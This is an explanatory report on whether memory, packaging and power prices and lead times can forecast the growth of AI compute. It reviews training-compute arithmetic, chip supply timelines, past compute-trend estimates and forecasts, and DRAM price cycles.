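# Component prices as leading indicators of frontier AI scaling

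## What is being forecast, and how prices and lead times could help

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on many thousands of specialized chips. The computing power they use ("compute") has grown quickly for years, so many forecasts of AI progress begin with a forecast of compute. The usual method is trend extrapolation, which assumes that compute will keep growing at its past rate.

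Component prices are another possible source of information. An AI chip needs fast memory and an unusual packaging step to work, and it needs a building with a grid connection before anyone can use it. Each of these has a price, a waiting time, or both, which outsiders can often observe long before the finished computers start up. A leading indicator is a published measure that tends to move before the quantity a forecaster cares about, as building permits move before the number of new houses. Whether component prices are leading indicators depends first on which quantity the forecaster is trying to predict.

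### Three meanings of "compute"

The compute stock is the combined computing power of all AI chips in operation at a given date. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak 8-bit operations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. These speeds are specifications on paper, and real performance can differ.

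Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the delay between sale and first use was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running by then; if it was two quarters, about 12 million were.

A single developer has access to much less compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of about 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Ownership is a poor measure of who uses compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. By Epoch AI's count, five hyperscalers, the companies with very large cloud data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's compute in late 2025.

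A developer's compute can also grow faster than the world's, for as long as its share keeps rising. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, projects that world compute will grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share 1.5-fold, so the company's compute will grow about 3.4-fold. Memory or packaging prices might help forecast the growth in world compute, but the company's share depends more on fundraising and rental contracts.

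Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The compute stock is measured in operations per second, so converting it to training compute requires knowing what share of the stock is used to train the model and for how long. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP.

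### The arithmetic of a training run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out two ways to estimate training compute. One counts operations from the model's architecture and the quantity of training data. The other starts from the hardware, which makes it the useful one for anybody watching components:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

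Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for data from other chips, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

For an example in round numbers, start with the H100's peak speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of these chips at 40% utilization for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds):

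100,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the developer uses 16-bit arithmetic, the peak speed roughly halves and so does the total.

This run would occupy about 6% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and about 0.6% of the world's operating stock. A developer could therefore double its largest run by giving it more chips or more days, even in a year when the world's stock didn't grow. The stock could also double while the largest run stayed the same size.

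The number of chips is also only one term in the formula. In Epoch AI's breakdown of past growth in training compute, more chips account for about 40% of the growth among the top ten models and 48% among the top five. Faster chips and longer training runs account for the rest (the analysis leaves out utilization). A chip shortage directly limits the number of chips, but a developer can partly compensate by training for longer.

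### From order to release

Nvidia pays other companies to make the chips it designs, so it has to reserve wafers, memory and packaging well before it has anything to sell. It discloses the total value of these supply commitments, which rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter, as Fortune (2026) reported in February. They had reached $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Few public figures cover an earlier stage of chip production. But because the commitments are reported in dollars, they can rise when memory gets more expensive, even if Nvidia doesn't order more of it.

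Manufacture begins with the logic wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon on which TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes dozens of processors ("dies") at once. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, explained in connection with TSMC's 3-nanometer process that newer generations of wafer take longer to make because they need more process steps. Epoch AI estimates that the die is made roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Its separate estimate, counted from the completed wafer, is 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14.

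SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (2024), by the market-research firm TrendForce, puts HBM's production time at more than two quarters from the start of the wafer to final packaging. That is one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, a standard type of DRAM. Adding a production line takes even longer. In 2023 TrendForce estimated that it would take 9 to 12 months to deliver and test the equipment.

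CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, then joins the processor and the memory stacks on one base. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks in Epoch AI's model.

Finished chips go into servers, which are then installed in data centers. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025 and had cut this to "within weeks" by late that year. The building takes far longer than the equipment inside it. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell in most US markets and cites the property firm JLL for a national average wait of four years for power. For the largest AI sites, *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (GlobeSt, 2026) reports Epoch AI figures of just over a year to about 3.6 years between construction and operation.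 *The Race for the Warm Shell* (Ambition Capital) credits xAI with an unusually fast 122-day build and 19 days from rack to training.

Large sites open in stages, so one site may have several relevant dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast a first phase at Microsoft's Fairwater site in March 2026 and full operation in September 2027.

The last steps are the training run, some further training and safety testing, and the release. Developers rarely publish a schedule for these, so the timetable below assumes three months for the run and three months from its end to release. It also assumes that installation takes one quarter and that the building is ready when the chips arrive.

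| Event | Months before release | Where the delay comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for grid power | about 57 | four-year average wait, from Lovely |
| Construction of the building starts | 27–33 | 18–24 months for the shell, from Lovely |
| Memory maker orders equipment for a new HBM line | 26–29 | 9–12 months, from TrendForce |
| HBM wafer starts | 17 or more | over two quarters, from TrendForce |
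| Logic wafer is complete and packaging starts | about 11 | 8–10 weeks before sale, from Epoch AI |
| Chip designer sells the chip | 9 | one quarter to install |
| Training run starts | 6 | assumption |
| Training run ends | 3 | assumption |

This table involves two kinds of lead time. A component lead time is the wait between ordering a part and receiving it. The project lead time runs from the start of a compute project to the release of the model trained on it, and it is well over two years for a project that needs a new building. Many of the project's steps overlap, and a fast builder can shorten them considerably.

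How much warning a signal can give depends on what is being forecast. News of HBM wafer starts would come about 17 months before a model's release, but only about 11 months before the same chips join the operating stock. Chip designers' quarterly sales reports appear around the time the chips come into use, so a price signal that arrives after those reports is too late to help much in forecasting the stock.

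If the compute stock is tripling every year, a three-month delay across the whole industry leaves the stock 24% below trend on any given date (3^(1/4) ≈ 1.32, and 1/1.32 ≈ 0.76). A long wait for electrical transformers can therefore matter to a forecast even if every planned site eventually opens.

An early signal about a part is of little use when the part is plentiful. The binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, and Epoch AI infers that packaging and memory were the main limits that year. Designers short of wafers could in principle have outbid the makers of phone processors, but for packaging they had almost no other buyers to outbid. The distinction is not exact, since Epoch AI elsewhere lists logic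 wafers among three bottlenecks that have been tight since 2023.

### Spending and price-performance

Money connects the parts to the total. Price-performance is the computing power that a buyer obtains per dollar of hardware, and it gives an identity:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. If spending rises by 70% and a dollar buys 30% more computing power than the year before, the amount of computing power bought grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2. The 70% and 30% are roughly the rates Epoch AI gives for growth in the hyperscalers' capex and for the historical improvement in AI chips.

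The identity holds only when spending and price-performance refer to the same goods, and in practice they often don't. Capex, for example, includes land and buildings. By the same Epoch AI estimates, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while hyperscaler capex rose about 70%. With a 30% gain in price-performance, that rise in capex would imply only about 2.2-fold growth (1.7 × 1.3). Chips may have taken a larger share of the budget, other buyers may have grown faster than the hyperscalers, or price-performance may have risen more than usual. Spending on chips alone is a closer match. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% on the year. With a 30% gain in price-performance, that money would buy about 2.7 times as much compute as a year earlier.

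Purchases are also a flow that adds to the existing stock, so the stock's growth rate adjusts gradually when growth in purchases changes. Suppose the stock triples in a year, from 1 to 3, so that the year's purchases are 2. If purchases grow 2.2-fold the next year, to 4.4, the stock reaches 7.4, about 2.5 times its previous level.

Component prices affect growth in compute through price-performance. If a part makes up a fifth of the cost of an installed AI computer, its price doubles, and the seller passes on the whole increase, the computer costs 1.2 times as much. Growth in price-performance then falls from 1.3 to about 1.08, and growth in compute bought falls from 2.2 to about 1.8. Compute purchases still grow by more than 80%, provided that buyers keep to their budgets. But a buyer who needs a fixed number of chips will increase the budget, so the higher price raises spending without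 reducing the compute bought.

As of 2025, spending on components was small compared with spending on the whole build-out. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers spent roughly $53 billion that year on logic, memory, packaging and other chip-level components, while annual capex was in the hundreds of billions. If component prices forecast anything, it is probably more because they reveal shortages than because they affect total cost.

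### Why a price rise is ambiguous

Strong demand raises prices, and so does lost supply. Imagine a market for memory stacks in which, at a price of P dollars, makers offer P thousand stacks a month and buyers want 200 − P thousand. Supply equals demand at $100 and 100,000 stacks. Now change one thing at a time:

| What changes | New price | New monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers want 40,000 more stacks at every price | $120 | 120,000 |
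| An accident leaves makers offering 40,000 fewer at every price | $120 | 80,000 |
| Buyers want 40,000 more, but factories are already full at 100,000 | $140 | 100,000 |

An observer who sees only the jump to $120 cannot tell whether output grew or shrank by a fifth. The case of full factories, where the price rises most and output does not change, is probably the most realistic for HBM over a few months, because a new production line takes so long to set up. Strong demand eventually raises output if makers trust the price enough to build, but only after the 9 to 12 months of equipment delivery and testing, plus the two quarters of production.

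The three targets also diverge when factories are full. The 100,000 stacks go to whoever will pay $140, so one well-funded developer's compute may grow rapidly that year while the world's total grows no faster than before. The price increase partly reflects that developer's buying.

A forecaster can resolve the ambiguity with data on quantities. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic, which were signing large new contracts, as the most likely cause. Chip sales were growing at the time, which supports that explanation. The price increase alone would have been just as consistent with many data centers opening late.

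### Lead times, spot prices and contract prices

Lead times are most useful where prices are slow to adjust. If a packaging line has orders for 120,000 units and finishes 10,000 a week, a new customer waits 12 weeks. If the orders double, the wait rises to 24 weeks, even if the list price stays the same. The wait also rises to 24 weeks if half the line breaks down, so a longer lead time, like a higher price, can result from either more demand or less supply.

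Double ordering also makes lead times less reliable. Buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need, or place the same order with several suppliers and plan to cancel the extras. The queue grows without a matching rise in real demand, and it can collapse quickly once supply improves. According to TrendForce, most HBM orders for 2024 had been placed by March of that year and could not be cancelled unless the product failed validation. Double ordering should therefore have been a smaller problem for HBM than in markets where orders are easy to cancel.

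The spot price is the price for small, immediate purchases. It can change daily, so it is the fastest of these measures, but it covers only a small share of the market and is affected by traders' inventories and sentiment. DRAM has an active spot market, as does NAND flash, the storage memory in solid-state drives. HBM has no comparable market because buyers reserve it so far ahead.

The contract price is what large buyers negotiate for a quarter or longer. It is closer than the spot price to what a cloud company pays, and it moves later. A spot price well above the contract price commonly means that the next contract price will be higher. In a November announcement, TrendForce (2024) called the fourth quarter a critical period for setting DRAM contract prices and expected DRAM prices to fall in 2025 because of weak demand and rising supply. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled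 that year. Weak prices for ordinary memory would have been a very misleading warning about AI, because the weakness was greatest in older types of DRAM.

Long-term agreements, multi-year contracts that reserve supply for a buyer, also make prices harder to interpret. Signing one is good evidence of what the buyer intends because it commits money. But the agreed price may then stay fixed while market prices change, and a series made up mostly of such fixed prices will show little change during a shortage.

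### What an indicator has to do

A signal has to pass a test of timing, a test of accuracy and a comparison with the trend. The timing test limits a forecaster in 2025 to what was public in 2025, before later revisions. Epoch AI's estimates of component use in the last quarter of 2025, for instance, draw on Nvidia's inventory at the end of January 2026 and on AMD's sales in the first quarter of 2026, so nobody could have used them to forecast that quarter, though they are valuable for explaining what happened.

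The relevant measure of accuracy is error on data that the forecaster did not use to build the method. A convenient way to express this error is the ratio between forecast and outcome. For example, a forecast of threefold growth, followed by twofold growth, is off by a factor of 1.5. Testing on fresh data is important here because the history is short and an analyst could try a very large number of component prices. Epoch AI's chip sales figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. If an analyst tests 20 useless series that are independent of each other, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work.

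The hardest test for an indicator is to forecast better than the trend does. Suppose compute grows threefold a year for three years and then twofold in the fourth. Trend extrapolation is right three times and off by a factor of 1.5 once. An indicator that points to threefold growth every year has the same record, so it adds nothing, however well it correlates with compute. An indicator that points to a slowdown every year catches the turning point but also gives three false alarms. A useful price series would give no warning in the first three years and signal the slowdown before the fourth. Such turning points are rare, so there will be few chances to test even a good indicator.

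Measurement error also limits the choice of target. Even the best-documented training totals in Epoch AI's database have a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. For estimates based mostly on guesses about hardware and training time, such as GPT-4's, the factor is about thirty. If an indicator improved forecasts of individual runs by a tenth, the improvement would be too small to detect in these data. The intervals for chip sales are much narrower, with the upper bound mostly about twice the lower. The world's compute stock is therefore a fairer target for testing component prices, even though people usually want to know the size of the next training run.

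## The compute trend and predictions that it would break, 2018–2026

A price signal is useful only if it forecasts compute better than extrapolating the compute trend does, so it matters how accurate extrapolation has been. Forecasters have disagreed about how steep the trend is, and several have predicted that it would soon flatten.

### Fitting the line

To estimate the trend, a forecaster collects models released over some period, estimates the training compute of each, and plots its logarithm against the release date. Growth at a constant percentage rate appears on such a plot as a straight line:

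log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (release date in years)

Regression finds the values of a and b that bring the line closest to the data. Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year. If b is 0.6, for instance, compute quadruples each year, or doubles every six months. The forecast extends the same line into the future.

Two models are enough for a crude estimate of how fast training compute has grown. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its May 2020 language model, with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a 1,600-fold increase in just over five years, or about 4.2-fold a year. A proper fit uses many more models, so that no single one determines the slope.

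Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. The interval is based on how widely the models scatter around the trend line. Differences within that range compound quickly. Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, and sixfold growth by about 7,800. The interval also depends on the assumption that growth continues at a constant rate, so it makes no allowance for a break in the trend.

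The choice of models and years can matter more than the interval. Most AI projects use little compute, so a trend line has to be fitted to the record-setting models alone to describe the frontier rather than the typical project. In a short series, one unusually large model near the end can change the slope of the line.

### Estimates from 2018 to 2025

*AI and Compute*, an influential early estimate published by OpenAI in 2018, found that the compute used to train breakthrough models had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law. After the image-recognition system AlexNet drew attention to deep learning in 2012, compute doubled every 3.4 months until 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year.

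Sevilla and colleagues got a much lower figure in 2022. According to Epoch AI's summary, they found that compute had doubled roughly every 20 months before deep learning and every six months since it began. Later estimates have stayed close to theirs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold growth a year for the most notable models since 2010.

| Estimate | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
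|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | most compute-intensive models, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | machine-learning systems since the start of deep learning | 6 months | 4× |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | most notable models since 2010 | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

OpenAI's line was steep partly because of which models it passed through. GPT-3 came out 92 months after AlexNet and used about 600,000 times as much compute, which is a doubling every 4.8 months. OpenAI's 3.4-month line rose faster because it ran well below AlexNet and well above GPT-3, the two best-known models of the period.

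The slower estimates have held up well. Fourfold growth a year from GPT-3 would have put the largest run of July 2025 at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 1.3 of Grok 4's training compute. It is harder to tell whether the largest runs have stayed on this trend since then, because developers disclose so little.

### CSET's forecast of a slowdown

In January 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a report with the same title as OpenAI's, *AI and Compute*. In it, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued that growth in training compute would soon slow, and perhaps already had, because training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and very large models caused communication bottlenecks between processors.

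Lohn and Musser's cost calculation starts with the petaFLOPS-day, the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). At its advertised maximum speed, a Google TPU v3 needed about 57 hours and $450 to do that much. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, so it would have cost about $1.65 million by this deliberately low estimate. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more accurate. They then extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend to the end of 2021, when a single model would have needed just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million.

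From there the line quickly passed the cost of some famous government projects. The last column of the table below is a recalculation that starts at GPT-3's $1.65 million and doubles every six months.

| Benchmark | Cost | Date on CSET's line | Date with a six-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 | end of 2025 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 | late 2026 |
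| One year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 | mid-2029 |
| US GDP | all of it | June 2026 | mid-2032 |

Lohn and Musser thought even the Higgs figure was improbable for one model in the near term. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and certainly well before 2026.

Cheaper computing barely changed this result. Lohn and Musser found that the price of computation had been flat since 2017. If it instead halved every four years, training costs would reach GDP in November 2026 rather than June, and if it halved every two years, they would do so in May 2027. The price has since fallen at close to the faster rate. By late 2025, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 bought about 2.3 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on the H100, according to Epoch AI's data on chip prices.

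*AI and Compute* estimates that about 35 million accelerators reach data centers each year, 28 million of them from Nvidia. It concludes that by the end of 2025 a model on the trendline would need every data center GPU in the world for three years. The chip count is far too high if it is meant to cover large AI chips. Epoch AI's sales table shows that Nvidia sold only about 770,000 of those in 2022, not counting January. But when compute doubles every 3.4 months, an error of about 36-fold moves the date by only a year and a half.

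The conclusion also holds for the actual stock of chips. At the end of 2025, the trendline was at about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. All 20 million H100e sold by then, running at 40% utilization, would have needed about three years to do that many operations. The close match with CSET's figure is partly luck, since Lohn and Musser assumed far more chips, and much weaker ones, than the industry actually had.

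The predictions that the 3.4-month doubling could not last were correct. GPT-3 had already used less than a fifth of the compute implied by the trend. Extrapolated to July 2025, the trend implied about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of Grok 4.

**Lohn and Musser assumed too fast a baseline.** They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, so they expected its end to feel like a slowdown, after which progress would depend more on better algorithms. Broader data from Sevilla and colleagues, published the same year, pointed to a doubling about every six months. That growth remained affordable for several more years and continued. Even at CSET's 2021 prices, Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, less than the first benchmark in the table. No known training run has yet tested the cost ceiling Lohn and Musser had in mind.

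The engineering limit did not stop growth at this pace either. Lohn and Musser noted that GPT-3 needed a machine comparable to one of the world's five largest supercomputers. By 2025 the leading AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips each, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

The wrong baseline also affected Lohn and Musser's advice. They recommended that governments concentrate on attracting and training researchers rather than outspending rivals on computing power. That advice may be sound for other reasons, but the expected slowdown was a large part of the case for it.

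Lohn and Musser also took the price of GPUs in 2021, which was two or three times retail, as a sign that computation might get more expensive as demand outran supply. But they noted that most GPUs at the time went into personal computers, gaming and cryptocurrency mining. By Epoch AI's estimate, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity were growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023. The price of graphics cards had given little indication of how many data center chips Nvidia could make once AI developers wanted them.

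### Epoch AI's limits for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined whether physical limits would prevent training compute from continuing to grow fourfold a year, a trend that leads to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The study deliberately left open whether anyone would pay for it.

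| Limit | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

(A token is a word or part of a word, or the equivalent in images and sound.) The latency limit exists because training steps must happen in order, and each takes a minimum time. A developer can process more data in each step, but the returns diminish beyond a certain point. Larger models then need more steps than fit into the available months.

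Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on training runs, followed by chips. It estimated how much power a run would need by starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 16,000 H100s. Each chip drew up to 1,700 watts including its share of the servers and cooling, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need about 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 GW.

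For supply, Epoch AI assumed that total US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary cloud and internet services would take 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times the 3 GW of late 2023. The largest company might have a third of the AI capacity and use 80% of its share, about 8 GW, for one training run. The trend could therefore continue to 2030, but with little spare capacity.

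Two years later, the power estimates look low. The highest estimate for a single campus was 5 GW by 2030, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, already has about 1.1 GW. OpenAI's whole fleet reached 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, close to the low end of the range estimated for a distributed training run in 2030. AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

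The construction pipeline is larger still. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count 60 GW of data centers under construction and defend a forecast that 43 GW will be added in 2027, while one prominent investor guessed about 25 GW. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the new capacity is split the same way, the US would add about 31 GW in 2027 on the higher forecast and 18 GW on the lower one. The higher figure is as much as Epoch AI had expected for all American AI in 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects 183 GW of new US capacity by 2032. Some of these projects will probably be delayed. But Epoch AI had extrapolated from utilities' plans and from an industry growing at 10–30% a year, and AI companies have since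 been willing to pay for much faster growth.

The chip range has held up better. Designers sold roughly 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2025. If annual sales keep growing 2.5-fold, they will have sold about 860 million in total by the end of 2029. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could gather 10–40% of the supply for a training run, which would be 86–345 million H100e, compared with its central estimate of 100 million.

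The order of the limits is less certain. Packaging and memory, rather than power, seem to have been the main limits on chip output in 2025, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that the shortage could move from data centers to chips. A forecaster who followed the study and watched only power would have watched the wrong market for part of this period. The limits on data and latency remain untested because they apply to training runs more than a hundred times larger than Grok 4's.

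### Longer projects as a brake

In September 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect slower growth. It argued that larger investments take longer to complete, and that investors will want to see the returns from one investment before they pay for the next. A developer planning to spend a thousand times as much on compute would probably increase its spending in tenfold steps. Growth slows as each step takes longer, even if no resource runs out.

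The estimate of lead times comes from asking what a developer has to build or buy at each level of spending:

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
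| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Overall, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though later in the same essay Epoch AI treats eight months as its estimate and four months as plausible. Some entries are judgments about how much a determined buyer could speed things up. For example, large US power plants have historically taken two to six years, and Epoch AI chose the low end because AI demand might remove some of the usual obstacles.

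Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. An extra year of waiting would lengthen this to 3.9 years and reduce annual growth to about 1.8-fold. By this simple calculation, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2032 or 2033 instead of around 2030. Epoch AI itself projects about 2035, because it assumes that delays accumulate from one step to the next. These figures measure compute in dollars, so the number of operations would grow faster as chips improve.

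Epoch AI applied the argument mainly to a developer's stock of compute. It thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers used a larger share of their compute for training. It also acknowledged that lead times can shrink, as they did in xAI's 122-day build. Investors might also find ways to judge returns before a model is on the market.

Spending by the leading developers has not slowed so far. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A little over a year is too short to refute a forecast that runs to 2035, but spending is clearly growing faster than the 2.2-fold rate the argument started from.

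The assumption that investors wait is probably the weak point. The large cloud companies have been building many sites at once, and Van Nieuwerburgh expects their capital spending in 2026 to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Developers can rent capacity that others began building years earlier. If projects overlap, a long lead time delays each one without reducing the number that finish in a given year. Lead times would matter more if investors lost confidence and returned to building one step at a time.

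### Measured growth in global capacity

The forecasts so far concern single models or single companies. The best data for the whole world are Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. In January 2026, Epoch AI published a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). It used the same method as for training compute, but fitted the line to the number of H100e sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. The rate therefore measures growth in new capacity, and growth in the total stock follows it only gradually.

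In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) reported a lower figure, about 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024 in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter.

Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year multiplies quarterly sales by 36, while 2.5-fold a year multiplies them by 16, so it matters whether the industry slowed during 2026 or the two estimates cover different periods. Epoch AI's January table is detailed enough to separate the two explanations. Nvidia is the only designer with data from the beginning, so its sales give the cleanest comparison. A line through Nvidia's complete quarters from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 rises 3.3-fold a year. Starting the line in the first quarter of 2024 lowers the rate to 2.7-fold.

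The later start date alone lowers the estimate from 3.3 to about 2.7, roughly three-quarters of the difference between the two published figures. The remaining drop, to 2.5, comes from the quarters added since January and any revisions to the older ones. It is small compared with the width of the January interval.

The start date has this effect because of one exceptional year. Nvidia's quarterly sales of computing power grew 5.8-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for the new H100. Growth slowed to 2.8-fold over the following year and was about the same, at 2.9-fold, between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. An even earlier start lowers the estimate again. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

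The full table is less reliable for the early years because its coverage changes. AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, so their existing sales look like growth. They account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of that year. A trend line fitted to all designers' complete quarters since 2022 rises 3.9-fold a year, faster than the published figure, while the line from 2024 still rises 2.7-fold. Including the incomplete last quarter of 2025 lowers the longer-run estimate to 3.4-fold.

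Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find the slowdown statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Other recent figures suggest continued growth at a similar pace. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI.

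Starting the line in 2024 makes sense if the surge of 2023 was a one-time response to ChatGPT. If such surges recur whenever a new use for AI takes off, leaving out the 2023 surge makes the forecast too low. The regression cannot distinguish between these cases because the data contain only one surge.

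## Memory price cycles before the AI boom

Forecasters can't use a trend line to predict a surge like the one in 2023, or a slump. Memory prices are an obvious place to look for early warning, because they have boomed and crashed repeatedly since the 1970s. AI had little to do with those cycles, but forecasters can compare each turn in prices with what happened afterwards to profits, investment and the quantity of memory shipped.

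### Why memory booms and busts

Memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so makers compete mainly on price. Demand can jump within months when a new kind of computer catches on, but supply takes much longer to respond. In the National Research Council's *Roundtable on Models for Cyclical Industries* (2004), the economist Kenneth Flamm said a chip factory takes one to two years to build, and that demand might be fading just as the new capacity arrives. Makers can do little about this mismatch because stored chips quickly lose value as better ones appear, and a used factory sells for little.

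The makers also tend to invest at the same time, because high prices give them all the incentive and the cash to do so. *Cyclical industrial dynamics* (Tan and Mathews, 2010) found that capital investment in the chip industry rises and falls with the cycle, although firms that invested during downturns did better afterwards.

Suppose that buyers want (200 − P) thousand memory chips a year at a price of P dollars, and that makers can produce 100,000. The price is then $100. A new factory takes two years to build. For every dollar the price is above $100, makers order capacity for another 1,000 chips a year, and they never close a factory. From year 2 onwards, buyers want 40,000 more chips at every price.

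| Year | Price | Output (thousands) | New capacity ordered (thousands) | Revenue (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 |
| 2 | $140 | 100 | 40 | $14.0 |
| 3 | $140 | 100 | 40 | $14.0 |
| 4 | $100 | 140 | 0 | $14.0 |
| 5 | $60 | 180 | 0 | $10.8 |

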